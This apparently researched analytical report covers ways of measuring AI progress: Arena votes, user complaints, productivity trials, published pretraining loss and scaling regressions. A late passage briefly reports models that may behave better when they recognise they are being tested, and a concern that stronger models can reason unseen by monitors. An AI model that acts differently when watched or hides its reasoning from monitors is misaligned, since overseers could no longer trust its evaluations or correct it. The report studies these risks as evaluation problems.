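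Training on Arena data can have a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget and different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. If those win rates worked like Arena votes, the gain would be about 200 points with no extra compute. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of people, so the gain in real votes could be quite different. Singh and colleagues found little benefit on other kinds of tasks.

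Comparisons over several years have a further weakness, because the ratings of many older models depend on votes from a time when people may have been asking different questions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

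### Style and length

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, and developers can train models to write such answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

Analysts can add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, and Arena has published ratings adjusted this way. The regression estimates how much a longer answer or more formatting raises the chance of winning, then calculates the ratings as if both answers had the same style. Suppose a model wins 64% of its votes against an older one, a lead of about 100 rating points, but the length of its answers alone would give it 57%, or about 50 points. The adjusted lead is then about 50 points.

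Adjusting ratings for answer length can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, and the regression can't always separate this from padding. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings together give a more reasonable range than either alone.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

In 2023 many people believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions and seemed to confirm this. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the most striking result, that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

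The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers without small factors and found that neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite".

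Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, about what guessing would give. The March version probably did better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test because many of the added numbers had small factors, such as 2 or 5, that it could find. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the decline probably came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning.

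The programming results were even more misleading. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. A user whose software expected plain code would have been right to complain, even though the model had become better at programming.

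Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. That is a reasonable default explanation, but similar complaints about Anthropic's Claude in 2025 turned out to be justified. Users began reporting worse answers in August and early September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports at first looked like normal variation.

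Anthropic then found three separate faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, requests went to the wrong servers, outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on September 12 that it had identified the causes and on September 17 that it had resolved the incident. In the explanation Willison quotes, it denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

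*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. An ordinary benchmark could easily miss a problem of that size. If the affected requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the overall score would fall by 3.2 points, while the standard error of the difference between two runs of a 500-question test is about 2.5 points. Thousands of users together make far more than 500 requests, so their complaints can be a useful warning. But complaints don't show the cause, which here was unrelated to the model's training.

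### Detecting a swapped or compressed model

Some tests check whether a service is running the model it advertises. One, Model Equality Testing, sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. It measures how often answers have the same token in the same position, then repeatedly shuffles answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

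Compression is harder to detect than a complete swap. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, or storing each parameter in fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize models by their writing. Such classifiers had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time, but they could tell a model from its quantized version only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing also usually missed quantization in the smaller models. A dishonest provider can make detection even harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognizing benchmark questions and sending them to the advertised model.

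Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare the service with its past behavior. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these prompts alternate unpredictably between two. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one token appears. Their monitor sends each of five such prompts three times. If both tokens were still equally likely, the chance that every prompt gave the same token three times would be (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

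A 23-day study of 53 services found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year. The method can detect a change, but not whether the model is now larger, better or merely running on different software.

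### Believed and measured productivity

People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even on their own recent work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomized trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers chose real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

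Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had predicted savings of 38% to 39%, so the developers weren't unusually bad judges.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 but considers its results unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. The table compares the second trial's results with those of the first and with the median answer in METR's 2026 survey.

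| Evidence | People | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' own estimate | 16 | 20% less |
| Early 2025, measured | 16 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Late 2025, measured, returning developers | 10 | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, measured, new developers | 47 | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
| Early 2026, survey | 349 | 67% less (a threefold speedup) |

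Survey respondents gave lower answers when METR asked about the value of their work rather than their speed, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times what they would have produced without AI. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise bother to do. If AI builds a dashboard in one hour instead of eight, the speedup is eightfold, but the dashboard may not matter much. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

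In another study, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 coding transcripts would have taken without AI. METR found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members, but treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People may be better at comparing tasks than at estimating the overall gain. Even a correct estimate would measure the combined effect of the model, the software around it and the user's growing skill.

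### Revenue and adoption

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

Todd also explains why this may not be a real acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have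 come from customers leaving OpenAI, and it can't keep gaining customers that way indefinitely.

Revenue depends on prices and on the number of chips available to serve customers. A company with no spare chips can earn more from a better model only by charging more for it. Revenue also pays for the next increase in training compute, so the two would tend to rise together even if scaling had only a modest effect on capability.

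Dubach, who writes a personal blog, cites three surveys in which 90% to 93% of developers use AI coding tools. At that level, adoption has almost no room to rise, however much the next model improves. Hours of use or the share of work that people delegate could rise further, but both also depend on price and habit.

### Making user evidence usable

A blind comparison between an old and a new model removes the effects of reputation and novelty. A study needs about 100 votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 64% win rate from an even split, and about 800 votes for a 55% win rate. Voters should also judge whether each answer is correct or usable, since a preference alone may reflect style.

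When tasks are fixed, users can't give each new model harder work. METR has suggested returning to fixed tasks for its productivity experiments, so that developers can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. The tasks would have to be realistic and kept out of training data, and some should be too hard for current models.

Researchers should record the dated model version and every setting they used, though these may not fully identify the system. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI over two months, each with a code meant to identify the system configuration that produced it. Each of the four dated versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Many of these may reflect harmless hardware or software changes, but users can't check. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes regularly sending a fixed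 set of prompts and using a continuous statistical test to detect changes in the answers. Researchers could run this monitor alongside a user study and discard results from periods when the service changed.

METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would avoid mistaking a change in who responds for a change in the models. A repeat survey could also check the participants' forecasts. In March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 and expected this to rise to 2.5 by March 2027.

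A panel can correct for rising expectations by including the same old model, unlabeled, in every round. Suppose people rate the old model 7 out of 10 in the first year. In the second year, they rate it 6 and a new model 7.5. Comparing the new model's score with the old model's first-year score suggests a gain of 0.5 points, but the gain is 1.5 points when both scores come from the second year. The old model should be open-weight so that researchers can keep and run an unchanged copy.

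The panel could also measure scaling by comparing models from one family with known training compute, such as the three sizes of Llama 3.1. This would show how much improvement users notice from each tenfold increase in compute, at least for that family and those tasks.

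## Using published pretraining loss in place of compute figures

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their closed models over several years. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, while benchmarks and user reports reflect the finished model, which may have gained from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute. A developer can also publish the loss without revealing the model's size, training data or budget, so it might replace the compute figures that outsiders can't get.

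In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) calculates loss by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 1.07. Researchers also call this log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program can store a token in −log₂(p) bits if the model gave it probability p, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. A million tokens of code would take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

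Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. In 机器之心's summary of the case, loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as easily as ordinary benchmarks. It can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Extra inference compute doesn't affect it, since written reasoning does not lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

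Testing on private text also helps. Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, explains that OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on its own private code because public benchmark questions may have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI keeps the test portion of this code out of the training data.

### The two curves

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from its codebase. The table gives the losses that overfeed.news and 机器之心 report. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

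| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

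Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied two weeks later with the company's own curve.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
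| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
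| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this gap doesn't show whose models are better, because each company tests on its own code and some code is much easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable.

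Even the slopes may not be comparable if the companies use different units. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 1.0 per token equals 0.25 per character, and a fall of 0.1 per token equals 0.025 per character, so changing the unit rescales the slope as well as the level. The safest comparison is between a company's own earlier and later slopes, because their ratio doesn't depend on the unit.

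### A sharp break in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

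The slope before the break averages uneven declines. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but the models after it returned to about the earlier level. The early slope therefore depends on how an analyst treats one or two models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since updated its post to say that the decline became 4 to 10 times faster, depending on the fit.

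One explanation is that research has sped up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027 and thinks AI will contribute to them. But a model released in early 2026 mostly reflects methods OpenAI chose in 2025, when AI was much less help with research.

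The other main explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI could then use the methods and computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by five or six months, long enough for a large training run of three to four months. Although gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, gw considers it the default explanation.

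Anthropic's curve helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations, because AI assistance with research should speed up both companies, whereas only OpenAI had a two-year stall. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years before. In the table, Anthropic's loss fell 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model.

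At least half of that speedup comes from unreleased models. If the series ends with Fable 5.2, which 机器之心 dates to September, the later rate is about 0.031 a year. Unreleased models steepen the recent slope because they appear on the curve before release, while most earlier models appear on their release dates. The endpoints are a crude measure of the trend, but they suggest that most of OpenAI's sevenfold change was specific to OpenAI. gw's explanation therefore seems more likely to account for most of the break, though faster research may well have contributed.

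The next few models should help to show whether OpenAI was mostly using up a backlog or research is now permanently faster. The decline in loss should slow down in the first case and continue at 0.156 a year in the second. At that rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, compared with about 18 and 28 months at the old rate.

### Whether the break is real

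Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, has pointed out that part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI tests on code, and newer models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall even if they became no better at predicting other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this objection. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text from after the models' training cutoffs. Models with low loss on one kind of text usually had low loss on the others. That makes a large distortion less likely, but it doesn't rule one out at a particular company. OpenAI could answer the objection directly by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

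OpenAI also switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 5% more code into each token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 in the old tokens, and the improvement from GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The switch came almost two years before the break, so it can't have caused the later fall, but it could have made the earlier years look flatter than they were.

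OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, but random error from a small sample is probably not the explanation. Suppose the gap between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1. With 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.003. Neighboring tokens of code are not independent, so the real error would be somewhat larger. That error could account for the difference between GPT-4 and o3, but hardly for a fall of more than 0.1. A small sample is more of a problem if it is unrepresentative, for example because it contains mostly one programming language that newer models were trained on more.

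### Converting loss into compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, an outsider can try to work backwards from the loss using a scaling law. In its simplest form, for a developer that divides its compute well between model size and data, the law is

L = E + kC⁻ᵃ

where C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and k and a are constants. Comparing two models removes k:

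C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from about 0.91 to about 0.76. If E is 0.3 and a is 0.1, compute increased by a factor of (0.61/0.46)¹⁰, or about 17. The next table repeats the calculation with other values of E and a. All the values used for E and a are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published either for this test.

| Loss that would remain, E | a = 0.1 | a = 0.05 |
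|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.3 | 17-fold | 280-fold |
| 0.5 | 95-fold | 9,000-fold |

The same two losses give answers that differ by a factor of about 1,500. The exponent matters so much because the formula raises the ratio to the 10th or the 20th power. E matters because a higher E leaves less avoidable loss, so a fall of 0.15 is a larger share of it.

These figures are also for *effective* compute, which includes gains from better methods, because the formula assumes that the methods stayed the same. The published losses are compatible with either a 17-fold or a 9,000-fold increase in effective compute. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra used 15 times as much training compute as GPT-4. With the 17-fold increase, better methods contributed a factor of only 1.1, and scaling explains nearly all of the improvement. With the 9,000-fold increase, they contributed a factor of 600 and explain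 most of it.

Loss is also an unreliable guide to compute when a developer over-trains its models. The fuller scaling law adds one penalty to the loss for limited model size and another for limited data. Suppose each penalty is 0.1 for a given model and both exponents are 0.3. A model a quarter of the size has a size penalty of 0.152. To reach the same loss, it needs a data penalty of 0.048, which takes about 11 times as much data and 2.8 times as much compute in total. Even with identical methods, two models with the same loss can therefore differ in compute by a factor of almost three.

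OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes a scaling curve that gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. This would be enough to estimate E and a, because only ratios are needed to calculate them. But the curve comes from models trained with the methods of that time, and OpenAI's new figures come from what it calls its current main evaluation dataset, so the old constants may no longer apply. If a developer published the losses and relative compute of a few small models trained with its latest recipe, outsiders could fit new constants without learning the absolute budget. They would still need to know how efficient the methods are to convert effective compute into FLOP.

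The conversion is still a rough check on explanations of the 2026 break. With E at 0.3 and a at 0.1, a fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.5-fold a year. That would be very slow for a leading developer, especially since better methods should have added to the growth. Such slow growth fits either gw's account of a stall or a tokenizer change that concealed some of the progress. The later fall of 0.156 a year corresponds to about 23-fold growth a year, which would be hard to sustain without a backlog.

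机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability, so loss is now a much better guide to a model's ability than its total training compute. Kaplan even thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Loss falls whether the improvement came from compute or from methods, which makes it useful for tracking base models but unable to isolate the effect of scaling.

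### What loss leaves out

Loss also leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI's scores are similar, at 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. Among the Llama 3.1 models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added between 4.5 and 10.8 points. At those rates, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken two to five tenfold increases in compute.

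The matching losses support a common belief that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. Li's knowledge test put o1 at 4.9 times the size of GPT-4o. A base model that large should have had a visibly lower loss if OpenAI had trained it with similar methods, so the size estimate was probably wrong.

Loss can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A policy that limited loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning.

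A lower loss does seem to raise the index score by itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even with no progress in reinforcement learning. The actual gain was 27, so a fall in loss does not add index points at a fixed rate. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in the best internal ones, but this affects o3 and Astra alike.

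METR also found that neither the ECI nor its own capability index showed a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a December 5 research note summarized by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible reason. Benchmark scores depend on how well a model predicts each token and how well it uses many tokens to work through a problem. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by reasoning better at length, even if its base model's loss barely changes.

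Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's scores rose 14 points in 2025, 2 from better base models and 12 from better use of long reasoning. If base models contributed 10 points in 2026 and long reasoning 4, the total would still be 14, and the index would show no break. This is plausible, but it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. METR calls it a hypothesis and says its notes go through less review than its research reports.

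The dates when capability gains sped up fit this view fairly well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, includes a later comment that breaks down the ECI by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, both accelerations came from a kind of training that hardly affects loss.

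The mismatch might also mean little, because neither scale has natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to people's intelligence, but not linearly. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.86 need not bring the same improvement as a fall from 0.81 to 0.76, so one curve can bend where the other doesn't, even if progress hasn't slowed.

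### Capability at a fixed loss

Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much progress happens without any change in loss. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

ECI = b₀ + b₁ × loss + b₂ × release date

The coefficient b₂, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the period, so capability at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was about the same whichever kind of text Ivanov used to measure loss.

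The numerator of the 52% describes the typical model among the 19, while the denominator describes the best models at each date, so the figure is not quite a share of progress. Developers that improve their base models may improve their post-training at the same time, and a regression on 19 models can't reliably separate the two. Limiting the sample to one company's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

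The sample also begins after the switch to reasoning models, which raised OpenAI's score by more than 15 points between GPT-4o and o1 at the same loss. An estimate that included the switch would probably attribute a larger share of the gains to post-training. The other 48% can't all be attributed to scaling, since better data and architectures also lower the loss.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. It might not, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning and inference, and might make faster progress there than open-weight developers did.

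### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the figures mainly to support a proposal for slowing AI development. Each developer would commit to keeping its models' loss above an agreed level until it could understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to relying on it as a limit.

One of Kaplan's objections is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model learned. These changes would not necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be very capable.

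A much smaller distortion would be enough to cancel almost the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model gives a probability of one in a million to 1% of the test tokens, those tokens alone add 0.14 to its loss.

Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose nothing by raising it, whereas making an ECI score look worse would require selling a weaker product or lying about the results. Companies now have little reason to inflate their pretraining loss, and a low figure may impress investors and recruits. Once a limit applied, they would have a reason to inflate it, and a curve that spanned the change could flatten even though the models kept improving.

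Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, so a loss measured before that stage would no longer describe all of the pretraining. Lorica notes another problem Anthropic raised, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

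Kaplan thinks heavier reinforcement learning could be less safe because a flaw in how one task rewards the model can teach it bad behavior. Anthropic ran an automated audit of four Claude models that were post-trained together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two in between; lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

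OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also score capabilities after training, test whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up research. Both companies have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The companies' losses can't be compared now because they were measured on different text and in different units. An evaluator with the promised access could fix this by rerunning the loss test on both companies' stored base models, using the same text and counting loss per character.

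## Separating scaling from other causes of progress

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores reflect effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency. Since both factors have risen year after year, even a perfect measurement of the product wouldn't show how much of its growth came from scaling.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the natural way to divide credit for its growth is in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and training compute grows 4-fold, scaling's share is ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%.

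| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Scaling's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 28% |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 56% |
| 8-fold | 1.5-fold | 84% |

If outsiders can only estimate that compute grew between twofold and eightfold, they can't tell whether scaling was a minor cause of progress or nearly the only one.

Collecting more models helps separate scaling from efficiency gains only if some of them depart from the common trend. If every developer quadrupled its compute and tripled its efficiency each year, a thousand models would be no more useful than two for separating the effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, so the newer model's much higher MMLU score must come from better methods.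 Epoch AI infers from the pattern among OpenAI's non-reasoning models that the compute needed for a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-20b may have learned from larger models whose compute the calculation leaves out.

### How errors in compute flatten the slope

To estimate what scaling contributes, analysts usually fit a line of capability against the logarithm of training compute. Random errors in the compute figures make this line too flat, because they spread the models out sideways on the graph without changing their scores. If the errors are unrelated to true compute,

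fitted slope = true slope × V_C / (V_C + V_error)

where V_C is the variance of the true log compute and V_error is the variance of the errors. When the errors vary as much as true compute does, the slope halves.

Errors of that size are realistic for closed models. Epoch AI's "Likely" grade means a 90% range of a factor of 10 in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of 4. Leading models released in the same year may well differ in true compute by no more than a factor of 4.

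If the regression also includes the release date, the credit that compute loses goes to better methods. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Scores then rise 10.8 points a year, 6.0 from compute and 4.8 from methods. If errors halve the slope to 5 points, the regression credits compute with 3.0 points and the date with the other 7.8, and scaling's share drops from 56% to 28%. The implied efficiency gain is even further off. At 5 points per tenfold increase, it would take 1.56 tenfold increases in compute to add 7.8 points, so efficiency seems to grow 36-fold a year instead of threefold. (In a regression with dates, V_C includes only the variation among models released at about the same time, which makes the problem worse.)

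If an analyst assigns each model of unknown size the typical size for its type, the true sizes scatter around the estimate and the slope of performance against size hardly changes. But inferring compute from a model's performance makes compute look more important than it is.

### What regressions have found

One way to reduce these problems is to compare models only within families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark results for 77 open base models from 21 families. They reduced the results to a few capability scores with principal component analysis, and the first of these accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family, that score closely followed a straight line (R² above 0.9):

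S = θ log C + ν

Each model family has its own θ, the gain from multiplying compute by a given factor, and its own ν, the level it starts from. No single return to scaling therefore applies to every developer.

Ruan and colleagues also express any model's capability as the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This works well for prediction. Using only weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks without knowing its size. But this Llama-2-equivalent FLOP is a form of effective compute, so separating the contribution of scaling from that of better methods still requires knowing the compute actually used in training.

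Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scaling from those of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law to 231 language models, assuming that efficiency grew exponentially, and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). By extrapolation, they estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute rose about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, scaling therefore accounts for 58% of the combined increase.

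Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over the possible orders in which the causes could be added. Suppose scaling alone would lower a model's perplexity from 100 to 40, better methods alone would lower it to 70, and both together would lower it to 30. Scaling gets credit for 60 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. The average is 50 of the 70 points, or 71%. By this measure, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which models they compared. Its share was 81% between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

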